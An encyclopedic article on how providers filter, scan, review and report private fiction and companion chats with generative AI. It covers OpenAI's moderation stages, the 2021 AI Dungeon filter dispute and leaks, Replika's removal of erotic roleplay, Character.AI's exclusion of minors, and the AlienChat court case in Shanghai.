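# Safety monitoring of private creative sessions with generative models

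## What a private creative session is and how a provider can monitor it

Safety monitoring of private creative sessions is the practice of filtering, scanning or reading the fiction people write with generative AI models to find child sexual abuse content, planned violence or other misuse. It became controversial in 2021, when players of the text game AI Dungeon objected to a new filter and to staff reading their private stories. It drew wider attention in 2026, as OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported users to police. Opinions on what companies should do fall roughly into three camps. Some people want private fiction left alone, others want companies to read suspicious sessions and report dangerous users, and a third group would restrict what the model writes without monitoring the user.

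### The session

A private creative session is fiction, roleplay or invented companionship that one user writes with a model and does not publish or share. The provider is the company that runs the app or the model and has the technical means to access the text.

In interactive fiction, the user and the model take turns narrating. A player of AI Dungeon might type that she forces the lid off a sarcophagus, and the model describes what climbs out. In character roleplay, the model plays a character. Hwb's *Character.AI*, a guide for families on the Welsh government's education site, describes characters that stay in role and remember recent chats, and that are based on real people, fictional ones or the user's own inventions. A user might question a ship's captain about a mutiny and get the captain's version. A companion app provides an ongoing friend, partner or character. Common Sense Media,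 a US nonprofit that reviews media for families, distinguishes such "social AI companions" from general chatbots by their main purpose, which is to meet the user's social needs. For example, a man might tell his AI girlfriend that he dreads a job interview, and the next evening she asks how it went.

The kinds overlap in practice. The Chai AI app hosts roleplay, stories and character chats, and users can make the bots they build public or private, according to *Chai AI*, a page by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. Making a bot public publishes the character but not the conversations other people have with it.

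A private creative session resembles several older kinds of writing but isn't quite the same as any of them. Unlike a published story, it has no audience. AI Dungeon makes this distinction in *How does content moderation work?*, which says that its community guidelines apply to what players publish and that unpublished single-player stories do not lead to flags, suspensions or bans.

A private creative session has no audience, like a diary, but the provider's model writes much of the text, so the user's words have to pass through the provider's computers. This is true even with encryption. AI Dungeon encrypts its players' stories, but its model cannot process encrypted text, so the system passes decrypted parts of the story to the model for each new reply.

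The nearest comparison to a private session may be a message to a friend. A friend can be frightened by a threat, turn out to be its target, or call the police, but a private session has no human recipient who could be hurt by the words or notice if the user meant them.

### One scene, followed through the stages

Suppose a novelist is drafting a thriller with ChatGPT. Her narrator, a sacked warehouse worker, describes in the first person his plan to burn down the depot with his former manager inside. She asks the model to write the night of the fire, including how he disables the sprinklers.

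OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, posted on 28 April 2026, describes what the company does with violent material. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had apologised to Tumbler Ridge, a Canadian town that had suffered a mass shooting, because the company had not alerted police to an account it banned the previous June. The post does not mention the case, as Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* pointed out. It is the company's own account of its procedure, written under pressure, and it contains no error rates.

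The first safeguard the novelist encounters is the model's own refusal. OpenAI trains its models to refuse to provide instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, but to allow neutral discussion of violence without operational detail. ChatGPT would probably write the fire and keep the sprinklers vague, so she would lose a few technical sentences. Only software has processed the text so far. The session stays in her chat history like any other. If she deletes it, OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* commits OpenAI to removing it from its systems within 30 days, unless it has safety or legal reasons to keep it longer.

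An output filter is a separate check that stops the model from producing certain text, whether or not the provider records anything about the user. AI Dungeon uses one to block content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. The system generates several candidate replies, and if one fails the check, the player receives another. Rarely, the model cannot produce an acceptable reply, and the player sees a message explaining what happened and how to continue. No person reviews the event, and the player receives no penalty. The arson scene should pass because this filter does not target arson.

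Some providers also check the messages users send to the model. When the roleplay service Character.AI blocks a message, it shows the user a notice that the message "may not meet our community guidelines and wasn't sent", according to ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms.

The next stage uses classifiers, which are programs that score text for the likelihood that it belongs to a prohibited category. A classifier can flag a session or account, which marks it for further action. OpenAI uses classifiers together with reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching to analyse users' behaviour as well as content. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files, so it cannot recognise a newly written story. OpenAI also notes that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or across several. The system may therefore rate a novelist who writes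 about the same fire every evening for a month as a greater risk than someone who asks about it once.

Classifiers sometimes flag harmless text as harmful, which is called a false positive. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that really involve the harm. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all sessions that involve the harm. If real arson plots are very rare among arson stories, even a good classifier will mostly flag people like the novelist.

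A flag can also change how long a company keeps the text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *How long do you store my data?* that it deletes an ordinary conversation from its storage within 30 days of the user deleting it. If its automated systems flag a chat as violating its usage policy, it keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. The rule does not require a person to confirm the flag first. OpenAI's April post does not mention notifying the user when a chat is flagged, so the novelist would probably keep writing without knowing.

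In human review, the provider's staff or contractors read flagged text. OpenAI's reviewers assess the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant patterns of behaviour over time. A stranger could therefore read much more than one chapter of the novelist's work. This wider reading is also her best protection, because it is mainly the surrounding chapters that make the scene look like fiction. OpenAI says it limits reviewers' access to user information, keeps the review work inside secure systems and binds reviewers to confidentiality. Reviewers can dismiss the flag, give it low priority, find a violation or pass the case on for closer review.

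People may read chats that no classifier has flagged, for reasons unrelated to safety. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, summarised reporting by 404 Media that OpenAI pays contractors to rate the chatbot's replies. The contractors do not see usernames, but they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes indicates where the person may live. OpenAI says a privacy filter removes personal information before contractors see the chats.

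When OpenAI finds a bannable offence, it aims to revoke access at once. It may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The novelist could lose her account and any chapters she had saved only there, while OpenAI may keep the banned material even after she asks for its deletion. OpenAI's moderation page, *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, last updated in July 2026, also lists milder measures, such as warnings and limits on access. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that in November the company added a step for people who try to find child sexual abuse material in ChatGPT. ChatGPT shows them a warning, removes the flagged conversation and pauses their access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities.

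A banned user can appeal, and OpenAI says it reviews appeals. On its moderation page, it says only that it "may" tell the user what it decided and why. Neither page makes clear how often appeals to OpenAI succeed. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for the first half of 2026, so about 11% of appeals succeeded. That figure cannot be read as an error rate for fiction, because the bans cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported regions, and most banned users apparently never appeal.

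The last stage is the referral, a provider's report of a user to police or to a body that passes reports to police. Providers usually report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports that the company sent to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. Laws and company policies differ on whether CSAM includes purely written fiction. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says the company bans users who try to get the model to write stories that place minors in sexual situations, and reports them to NCMEC "when apparent CSAM is involved", but does not say whether a story alone can meet that condition. Most reports to NCMEC probably don't concern prose, since 12,614 of Anthropic's 15,079 reports came from hash matches, which identify copies of files already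 known to be abusive.

OpenAI handles threats of violence differently. It escalates cases with signs of serious real-world harm to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the level of risk. It notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI keeps its criteria flexible to cover users who don't specify a target, a means and a time. The novelist's narrator has named all three, but a reviewer should clear the novelist after judging that the depot and the manager are invented.

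OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but did not say how many users or conversations they came from (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Its Europe privacy policy also allows disclosure more broadly than the threshold in the April post. Under the policy, the company may share information about a user's interactions with authorities, in compliance with the law, if it determines "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms. The police decide what happens after a referral. A successful appeal would restore the novelist's account but would not undo the report.

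### Three acts that people run together

These stages involve three different acts: limiting what the model writes, monitoring what the user writes, and punishing or reporting the user. Arguments about "moderation" often treat them as one.

Refusals and output filters restrict the model. A novelist who can't get a scene from it can still write it herself. Monitoring begins when the provider uses a classifier or a human reader to examine sessions for signs about the user, and it can leave a record even if the provider takes no action. Bans and referrals affect the user directly.

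A provider can limit what its model generates without routinely reviewing private sessions or penalizing users. AI Dungeon limits its model and attaches no consequences to private play. It says its staff read players' inputs only when a player gives permission for support or submits feedback that includes the current prompt. Character.AI does all three. Its guidelines, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Automated Moderation and Human Review Disclosure*, provide for automated moderation, human review and limits built into the models, and violations can lead to suspension, a permanent ban or referral to law enforcement.

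A provider nearly always has to monitor private sessions to punish violations in them. On a public forum, another user can report a violation, but a private session has no other user, so the provider has to find it itself.

Limiting is harder to separate from punishing than from watching a person over time. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat that shows signs of a fixation on violence. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company may pause the account if this happens several times. Ending one chat limits the model, but a company that counts the endings and suspends the user for them is watching and punishing that user, even if no human has read the chats.

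### Five questions for judging an arrangement

Whether a particular mix of these acts is legitimate depends on five questions. One is whether the provider can state a legal basis for examining the text, which may be a law, contract, consent or recognised interest that permits or obliges it to do so. Another is whether the monitoring is necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would achieve the same protection.

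Even necessary monitoring can be disproportionate. It is proportionate only if the harm it prevents is serious and likely enough to justify the burden on everyone it affects, including people flagged by mistake. It also matters whether the provider tells users beforehand, in terms they can understand, who or what may read their sessions, and whether it notifies them when it acts against them. A further consideration is whether users can appeal, which requires reasons they can answer and a reviewer with the power to reverse the decision.

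## The AI Dungeon dispute of 2021

Latitude, the Utah startup that develops AI Dungeon, no longer moderates unpublished single-player stories. Between April and August 2021, it ran an error-prone filter over private stories, had staff read some of those the filter caught, and banned some players by mistake. It did much of this under pressure from OpenAI, which supplied the game's language models.

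### From a student project to GPT-3

Nick Walton, a computer science student at Brigham Young University, built the first AI Dungeon at a hackathon in spring 2019. He had just taken up Dungeons & Dragons and wanted a digital game master that could respond to anything a player tried. That version used a small model from OpenAI's GPT-2 series, and its stories soon stopped making sense. OpenAI released a much larger GPT-2 in November, and Walton relaunched the game with it in December, according to 50 Years of Text Games' *2019*, an essay on the game's history. He also fine-tuned the model, training it further on a small set of multiple-choice adventures copied from the website ChooseYourStory.com. The game drew 100,000 players within a week and passed a million by February 2020. Walton and his brother Alan founded Latitude to run it.

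Sexual content and complaints about it were part of the game from the start. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) describes players who came to love how fluently the model wrote about sex and others who encountered sexual content by accident, for instance when they tried to mount a dragon. In the game's first months, players also posted examples of the model writing children into sexual scenes. Latitude added an optional "safe mode" that blocked suggestions containing certain words. Some players found that it improved the erotica because the model used analogies and euphemisms instead.

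In July 2020 Latitude gave paying players of *AI Dungeon* access to "Dragon", a much better model based on OpenAI's new GPT-3 and fine-tuned by Latitude on data from the game. Latitude's launch announcement said the two companies had spent several weeks preparing it. Anyone could download GPT-2, the game's earlier model, and run it without OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own systems and sold access to it, so Dragon players' text now had to go to OpenAI to generate each new passage.

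OpenAI required most GPT-3 customers to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but Wired reported that OpenAI exempted Latitude. OpenAI also promoted AI Dungeon in its marketing. Latitude experimented with a filter that replaced the word "rape" with "respect", then dropped it. As late as February 2021, Walton told Utah Business that the company wanted to help players avoid content they didn't want to see and did not intend to police their stories.

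### Two accounts of the discovery

OpenAI told Wired that it discovered in April 2021, through a new monitoring system, that some players were typing words that led the game to generate stories about sexual encounters involving children. OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately.

Latitude's *OpenAI and Filters*, an apology it published after changing suppliers, gives a different order of events. Latitude says it learned in early 2021 that players were publishing stories that depicted the sexual exploitation of children, and that it opened talks with OpenAI. OpenAI then changed its content policy to prohibit such material, a decision Latitude says it agreed with.

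Both accounts could be partly true, since Latitude may have found the problem in published stories while OpenAI found it in what players typed, but they have different implications for privacy. If the problem first appeared in published stories, Latitude could have started with its public library without opening unpublished work. If OpenAI's version is right, the discovery came from monitoring what people typed into the game, whether or not they published it. OpenAI's account has the advantage of dating from the time, while Latitude wrote its own later and had a reason to present itself as the company that raised the alarm. Neither account gives the number of stories or players involved.

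The companies also differ on what OpenAI demanded. Latitude says it had to either build its own filter in a very short time or adopt OpenAI's, which would have blocked sex and fantasy violence of the kind common in adventure games. It built its own because, it says, "the risk of getting shut down was real." An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired in May that Latitude now had to use OpenAI's filtering technology. By August OpenAI's filter was also stopping players, so Latitude probably launched its own filter first and had to add OpenAI's later.

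### How the filter failed

Latitude switched on the filter as a test on 26 April 2021 without telling anyone. Players whose stories tripped it saw an error message saying that the AI didn't know what to say, and they began to speculate about censorship. In a list published the next day and quoted by Utah Business, Latitude said it was trying to block sexual or suggestive content involving minors, including fantasy material such as "loli", a term for sexualised childlike characters. It promised to keep allowing consensual adult sex, violence and profanity.

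In a passage quoted by the French AI news site ActuIA, the same blog post disclosed that Latitude would have people read flagged content to improve the model, enforce its policies and comply with the law. The company then explained on its Discord server that a reviewer would stop reading if the flag looked wrong. If it looked right, staff "may look at the user's other stories" for signs of prohibited use, as Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reported.

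Many flags were wrong. Players complained to Wired that they couldn't mention an "8-year-old laptop" without setting off a warning. One player told Vice that the filter barred the AI from mentioning the children of a mother in a story, so she couldn't hug them goodbye before work. The same player's story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle was flagged right after a swear word. TechSpot (2021) reported a flag on a question about a "stupid green-jacket-wearing British boy". Walton told Vice that the flags on the mother and the ballerina were errors and that Latitude was working on a way for players to report such mistakes.

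The filter's errors were probably due to its crude method. In *AuroraPurgatio*, a May 2021 analysis of the game's training data, the player Aurora described the filter as a set of regular expressions, which are search patterns for strings of characters. Such a pattern can find the words "8-year-old" but can't tell whether they describe a child or a computer. It also misses prohibited scenes that use none of the expected words. Vice saw screenshots of text that should have triggered the filter but hadn't.

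The filter's error rate is uncertain because the evidence is mainly screenshots and complaints. Screen Rant (2021) found in its own tests that the system mostly worked and concluded that false flags seemed to be the exception. Latitude later wrote that even players who understood the policy had difficulty creating stories because of all the false positives. Both accounts can be true, because a filter that rarely errs on a single turn can still interrupt most long stories. If it wrongly flagged one turn in 200 at random, for example, a player writing a 300-turn story would have about a 78% chance of at least one false flag.

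The first version of the system banned accounts automatically, and Latitude admits that some of the banned players had done nothing to deserve it.

### Bans for text the model wrote

Some players lost their accounts over passages they hadn't written. This could easily happen because GPT models kept no record of a story between turns, so the app sent recent text back to the model along with the player's new line. At one stage this included the last eight exchanges, according to 50 Years of Text Games. Text the model wrote on one turn therefore became part of its input on the next. An anonymous reader commenting on Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) claimed that players were banned automatically when they submitted the AI's own text back to it. The comment is weak evidence for this mechanism, but Latitude confirms that the AI generated unsafe content in players' stories and that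 this led to some of the bans.

Players looked for the source of the material. Aurora recovered a file of training text that Walton had removed from the game's public code archive in December 2019. It contained 93 adventure stories that, according to Aurora, Latitude had picked by hand. Aurora searched it for prohibited themes and found fictional sexual assault and violence, including scenes with minors. To check that the current models still reflected this file, Aurora entered names of characters unique to it, such as "Count Grey". The AI placed them in the same kinds of scenes as in the original stories. Writers at ChooseYourStory, who had never agreed to the use of their work, had also begun to notice their characters' names in the game.

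Aurora was openly hostile to Latitude, and a word search can't show how much a particular file influenced a model as large as GPT-3. Latitude nevertheless conceded that its training data contained unsafe content. It removed the content players had found and trained a new model. When the problem continued, Latitude investigated further and concluded that the base model, which OpenAI controlled, also contained unsafe data.

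Automatic bans are based on the assumption that the text in an account is evidence about its owner. That assumption is doubtful when a model wrote much of the text and was trained on material of the prohibited kind. Latitude could probably have checked who wrote what, because its database distinguished players' typed actions from the AI's replies. This check wouldn't settle every case, since a player can steer a model towards a scene without writing the worst sentence in it, but it would have spared players who had only received such a sentence from the model.

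### What players objected to and what they accepted

Players reacted immediately. They announced that they were cancelling subscriptions, and some moved to rival services. The volunteers who ran an unofficial Discord server temporarily closed it so that they could sleep. The game's rating on Google Play, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6 within weeks, according to Utah Business.

Few players quoted in news reports defended sexual stories about children. A player known as Mimi, who claimed to have written more than a million words with the game, told Wired that the community felt betrayed because Latitude would scan and read private fiction. Mimi's output included poetry, Twilight Zone parodies and erotica. Mimi and other upset players accepted that the company might want to police publicly visible content.

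A Discord user called Wolfe granted that a ban on underage content might be "perfectly acceptable to almost everyone", but expected Latitude to keep widening its enforcement. This proved partly correct by August, when some players were running into OpenAI's filter, which Latitude acknowledged went beyond its own content policies.

Two players told Vice that they used explicit scenes therapeutically. One, a married man, explored BDSM fantasies that his wife didn't share. The other, CabbieCat, a survivor of child sexual abuse, valued being able to pause or edit a scene at will, and compared the new policy to discovering "a hidden camera in the bedroom". Their testimony can't establish that the game helped them clinically, but it shows a problem that better software might not have solved, because a survivor's account of abuse can closely resemble the text Latitude was trying to find. A human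 reviewer might clear the account, but only by reading what the survivor most wanted to keep private.

Some critics also rejected the filter's purpose. One Twitter user, whose post TechSpot reproduced, asked how any of this would protect a real person. Aurora argued that the law protected fictional writing of this kind, including the stories Latitude had used for training.

In its defense, Latitude said in a statement quoted by Screen Rant that it was committed to freedom of thought and expression but had "zero tolerance" for sexual content involving minors. Walton told Vice that people looked at stories only in the "very few cases" that broke the rules, to check the automated system and remove the violating content. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Wired that "content moderation decisions are difficult in some cases, but not this one."

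Most of the protesters could have accepted what Altman said about the rule, but he didn't address their complaint, which was about how the companies were enforcing it. Walton's reassurance was also flawed, because staff had to open a story to find out whether it broke the rules. The number of private stories they read therefore depended on how many the filter flagged, including false positives. Three weeks after the first blog post, Utah Business found that Latitude had still not responded to players' concerns.

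### Two leaks

Players soon learned that strangers had also been able to read their stories. The first leak came from a flaw in the game's API, the interface through which its apps requested data, and it put every adventure since 16 December 2019 at risk. Symmetrical Data Security's *AI Dungeon Public Disclosure Vulnerability Report* (2021), a repost of the finder's own write-up, explains that when a player voted on a story, the app sent the story's number to the server. The server then sent back information about the story, even if it was private, and a carefully worded request could extract the full text and the username. The numbers ran in sequence, so a program could start at 1 and count upwards. The finder, who used the name AetherDevSecOps, retrieved about 1,000 items a minute.

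AetherDevSecOps had reported the same flaw once before, and Latitude had fixed it, but it came back. AetherDevSecOps reported it again on 19 April, a week before the filter went live. When Latitude announced that staff would read flagged stories, it knew that an outsider had just downloaded private stories in bulk. Players did not know this. In *2021 API Vulnerability*, Latitude concedes that it took too long to disclose the incident and that the finder went public as a result. It also says that, to its knowledge, nobody else used the flaw. However, the finder had noted that Latitude had no alerts for unusual traffic, which weakens that assurance.

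Before deleting the stories, AetherDevSecOps used them to estimate how much of the game was sexual. The download covered all of the roughly 343,000 adventures that players created over four days in April. AetherDevSecOps discarded the AI's replies, opening prompts, multiplayer games and copied adventures, and kept at most five adventures per user, which left 188,000 adventures containing 3.9 million actions that players had typed. A program then searched the actions for words from a list. It marked an adventure as explicit if it found a word that people use only in a lewd context. If it found only ambiguous words, it gave the adventure just the broader label NSFW ("not safe for work"). By this method, 31.4% of the adventures were explicit and 46.3% were NSFW.

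AetherDevSecOps called these figures lower bounds because the word list was incomplete. They could also be too high, since a single listed word was enough to mark a long adventure that was otherwise not explicit. The percentages are of adventures, not people, so they don't support the finder's remark that almost half of the userbase was involved in NSFW stories. The count also didn't separate stories about children from the rest. It does show that explicit language was common in private play, so a leak or a poorly targeted filter could expose a great deal of sensitive writing.

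The second leak came from the safety work. On 27 May 2021 Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 excerpts from AI Dungeon stories on the anonymous message board 4chan. Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor for Taskup, a company used by a data-labelling vendor that OpenAI had hired. The contractor labelled text to help OpenAI identify written sexual content involving children. Latitude says that OpenAI had shared some of the game's data for this purpose without Latitude's knowledge or permission.

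The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify a player. Nobody published it. Latitude thinks the player may have typed real names and places into a story. This is a risk with any private fiction, because removing a username leaves identifying details in the text. OpenAI told Latitude that it had stopped sending samples to the vendor.

Latitude again waited to tell players. It blames its lawyers, who advised it to finish reporting to the European data protection authorities first, and OpenAI, which at the time had to approve Latitude's communications and took longer than Latitude wanted. The two leaks came to light about a month apart, and Latitude says people often mistake them for a single incident, but their causes were quite different. Better security would have prevented the leak through the API. The contractor behind the other leak had been given access for OpenAI's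 labelling project, so the surest protection would have been to send out fewer stories, or none.

### The August compromise

In mid-August 2021, Latitude announced a new arrangement with OpenAI in a statement quoted by Techdirt. Until then, the game had stopped when a player's input triggered OpenAI's filter. Under the new arrangement, the system would send that input to one of Latitude's own models, which would write the next passage. For example, if the filter flagged the gore when a player's knight beheaded an enemy, Latitude's model would continue the fight instead of leaving the player stuck.

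Latitude's models were slower, but players could now write under Latitude's own content policies. These were looser than OpenAI's but still prohibited the sexual exploitation of children. In the same month, Latitude ended manual moderation, saying it agreed with players that the practice invaded their privacy.

The compromise kept automated checking, since a filter still had to scan each request to route it. A positive result now determined which model answered, and no employee had to decide whether the player was dangerous.

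Whether the human review was necessary depends on OpenAI's aim. Latitude says it had to moderate stories manually to remain compliant with OpenAI, yet less than four months later OpenAI agreed to an arrangement that let Latitude stop. If OpenAI wanted to keep its own model from producing this material, rerouting achieved much the same thing without anyone reading private stories. Rerouting would not have helped identify people who might harm children. Latitude's apology doesn't mention any case in which reading stories led to a real victim or offender, though there may have been some.

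### OpenAI's power as supplier

Players had accounts with Latitude, but the decisions that affected them often came from OpenAI. OpenAI changed the content policy and set the deadline. According to Latitude, it also required the manual review and controlled what Latitude could say about the contractor leak. The usual ways for customers to object did not reach OpenAI directly. Bad reviews on Google Play and cancelled subscriptions hurt Latitude. A banned player could complain to Latitude and might get the account back, but Latitude could not change the policy behind the ban.

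The arrangement also let each company shift responsibility to the other. Latitude could say it had acted under threat of losing its only supplier, and OpenAI could say it had asked a customer to stop a clear abuse. Most of the evidence for OpenAI's control comes from Latitude, which had an interest in sharing the blame. But OpenAI confirmed part of this account at the time, telling Wired that it had demanded immediate action and that Latitude had to use its filtering technology.

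Latitude was responsible for other failures. It launched the filter without warning players, left the API open a second time, and fine-tuned its model on stories it hadn't properly screened. Latitude accepts responsibility for choosing its partners and says it no longer works with the employees and consultants whose advice it came to regret.

In the longer term, Latitude sought to depend less on any one supplier. In a later roadmap, it reported that it had rebuilt Griffin, the less powerful of its two main models, on GPT-J, an openly available model that companies can run without its creator's permission. Latitude later replaced OpenAI as its primary provider and began requiring stricter data protection from its suppliers. Without such terms, it could promise players that its own staff wouldn't read their stories, but it couldn't promise the same for everyone else who received the text.

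## Companion apps: what happened when intimate roleplay was restricted

Restricting a companion app can distress its users even when nobody reads their chats. AI Dungeon's players had objected mainly to how the companies enforced their rule, but companion app users often objected to the restriction itself, because it changed or removed a character they had talked to for months or years. This happened on Replika in 2023 and again across China in 2026. Character.AI shut minors out of its chats, and a Shanghai court jailed the developers of the AlienChat app over what it wrote for its users in private.

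### Replika

The US company Luka runs Replika, which lets users set up a virtual friend, mentor or romantic partner. Until February 2023, subscribers could also flirt with their companions and engage in sexual roleplay.

On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Its full decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), gives the reasons. Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. It could send sexually explicit replies to children, and it didn't block users who made clear in conversation that they were minors. Luka disputed part of this, saying that its mobile app already had an age check and that adult content was behind a paywall.

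Luka complied with the order, which applied to Italy, by blocking access from there. It also removed erotic roleplay for everyone else, which the order did not require. Luka's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, said it was necessary to establish safety and ethical standards, according to The Standard's *When your AI chatbot stops loving you back*. Whatever the company's main motive, adults around the world lost a feature they had paid for after a complaint about children in Italy. Better age checks would have addressed that complaint more directly.

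Luka enforced the change entirely through the model. It banned nobody for sexual roleplay, and no employee had to read a chat. Without warning, companions that had played along began answering "let's change the subject". *AI Gossip* (2025), a philosophical paper on chatbots, quotes posts in which one user described crying after a last loving conversation and another compared the change to being in love when "your partner got a damn lobotomy".

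*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) measured the reaction on Reddit. The researchers collected all 12,793 posts from January and February 2023 in forums with "replika" in their names, and used software to classify each post's tone. Users wrote about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day before the restriction, and about 141 negative and 60 positive posts a day afterwards. Negative posts rose from about 25% of all posts to 38%. The researchers found no similar shift at the same time in 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the change in tone probably wasn't due to the time of year or a general dislike of updates.

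Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% of posts to 0.65%. Mentions of refunds rose from 3 to 321. The researchers also read 100 of the posts that the software had classified as sad. They found explicit sadness in 65, and 40 linked it to losing the companion altogether. In response to the distress, forum moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

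These numbers describe people who post in Replika forums, who are probably more attached to their companions than most users. Users who didn't mind the change had little reason to write about it. The researchers acknowledge that the Reddit data can't prove the update caused the distress, so they ran an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps. Participants imagined an update after which their companion either stayed the same or became cold and rejected them. On a 100-point scale, expected mourning averaged 8 when nothing changed, 51 when the companion turned cold, and 39 when it turned cold but the company offered to restore the original. The scenario was hypothetical and didn't mention sex. The experiment supports the idea that a sudden change in a companion's character hurts users, but it doesn't show whether erotic roleplay is good for them.

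Some users had never wanted the sexual content. In *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of Replika reviews, one reviewer had installed the app to discuss problems and found the conversation becoming uncomfortable. Another received unrequested "sexy images" and asked if this was "some sort of Replika OnlyFans". In twenty-one reviews, 2.6% of the sample, users criticised the company itself, and one accused it of using sex to sell the app and then denying it. Making erotic roleplay opt-in for adults would have helped these reviewers without taking it away from the people who mourned its removal.

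Luka partly reversed the restriction on 24 March 2023. Users who had joined before 1 February could return to their original companions and resume erotic roleplay, but in May the company told the Garante that it had disabled explicit content for new users. For Italy, it promised a paid version with romance but no sex.

The Garante agreed in June 2023 to suspend its order if Luka improved its privacy policy and age checks. It also asked for a plan to keep out under-18s, and suggested that this could include analysing users' language. Luka built a system that detects when users identify themselves as minors and makes them confirm their age again. A privacy regulator's intervention thus led to more automated scanning of private conversations. An adult who is flagged only has to pass the age check again, but the system has to examine what adults write in order to find the children.

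In May 2025 the Garante announced a €5 million fine against Luka on the grounds that, in February 2023, the company had no age verification, had an inadequate privacy policy, and had not identified a legal basis for its uses of personal data. According to the Garante's *AI* (2025), a press statement on the fine, Replika's newer age checks still had several deficiencies. Luka's appeal was pending at the time of the announcement. The authority opened a separate investigation into how the company trains its model.

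### Character.AI

Character.AI restricts both what its characters write and who may talk to them. Its guidelines allow human review, but according to ConductAtlas, as of May 2026 they didn't specify which data reviewers could see or how long the company kept reviewed material. The company's safety pages mention contracted moderators and vendors, so the person reading a user's roleplay may not be a Character.AI employee. An adult can't tell from the guidelines how likely review is or what would prompt it.

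In 2025 the company stopped under-18s from talking to its chatbots. It was facing several lawsuits that alleged serious harm, including one, since settled, by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had killed himself. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) found Reddit threads full of teenagers pleading for alternatives after the ban.

Excluding minors is a much blunter measure than filtering. A 17-year-old who was writing a detective story lost access along with one who was in a sexual roleplay or confiding suicidal thoughts. But a ban on minors is better for privacy in one way, because the company only needs to know users' ages and doesn't have to judge the content of minors' stories. Finding out their ages may still involve scanning what people write, as on Replika.

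### AlienChat

Two developers launched AlienChat in Shanghai in 2023 as a companion app for young people. They connected it to overseas language models without completing the security assessment and registration that China requires. A user reported the app, and in April 2024 police arrested the developers and the service stopped. By then it had about 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 had paid a total of 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000) in membership fees. In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court sentenced the developers for producing obscene materials for profit, one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months.

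The court's main evidence was a police assessment of 12,495 chat segments from 150 randomly chosen paying users. The assessors classed 3,618 segments, or 29%, as obscene, and these came from 141 of the 150 users. Sexual conversation was evidently normal among paying users, but the sample excluded the other four-fifths of registered users. To obtain these figures, the authorities had to examine the intimate chats of 150 people who were not on trial.

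Prosecutors had charged the developers with disseminating obscene materials, but each chat had gone to only one person, who had helped to write it. According to Zhang (2026), in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, the court accepted that the chats lacked the characteristics of dissemination and convicted the developers of producing obscene materials instead. It held that China's interim rules on generative AI make a provider responsible as the producer of what its model generates.

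The court also found that the developers had played a decisive role in the content through their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's messages. These included the phrase "explicit sexual content is allowed". As evidence of harm, the court cited the amount of obscene material, the number of members and the income, all far above the thresholds for a crime. By this reasoning, many private chats can together cause serious social harm even if nobody else sees any of them.

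In *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk*, Cao (2026) quotes two Chinese legal experts who defended the result. Xu Hao, a lawyer, argued that the chats may look private but the underlying models and platforms are public. Zhu Wei, an associate professor of law, said that sexual behaviour in private chats stops being a private matter once an uncontrolled, profit-driven platform amplifies it. Both arguments are stronger against the company than against its users, because selling sexual roleplay to thousands of people is a public business but doesn't make any one customer's conversation public.

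The defence lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, replied that the chats were one-to-one, that nobody had shared them publicly, and that users had steered them towards sex. "So, did this harm the users in any way?" he asked in the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*. He said his client had edited the prompts to make the companions livelier and better at meeting emotional needs, and that the foreign models tended to produce pornographic replies anyway. He asked for experiments to test whether the same prompts would always lead to pornography, which could have shown how much the prompts contributed. But his account of his client's intentions is hard to accept in full, because Zhou himself described a prompt that told the model explicit sexual content was "expected".

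Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, raised a different objection. He argued that the developers supplied a tool and at most helped users generate pornography. He questioned punishing them for helping when the authorities hadn't charged the users.

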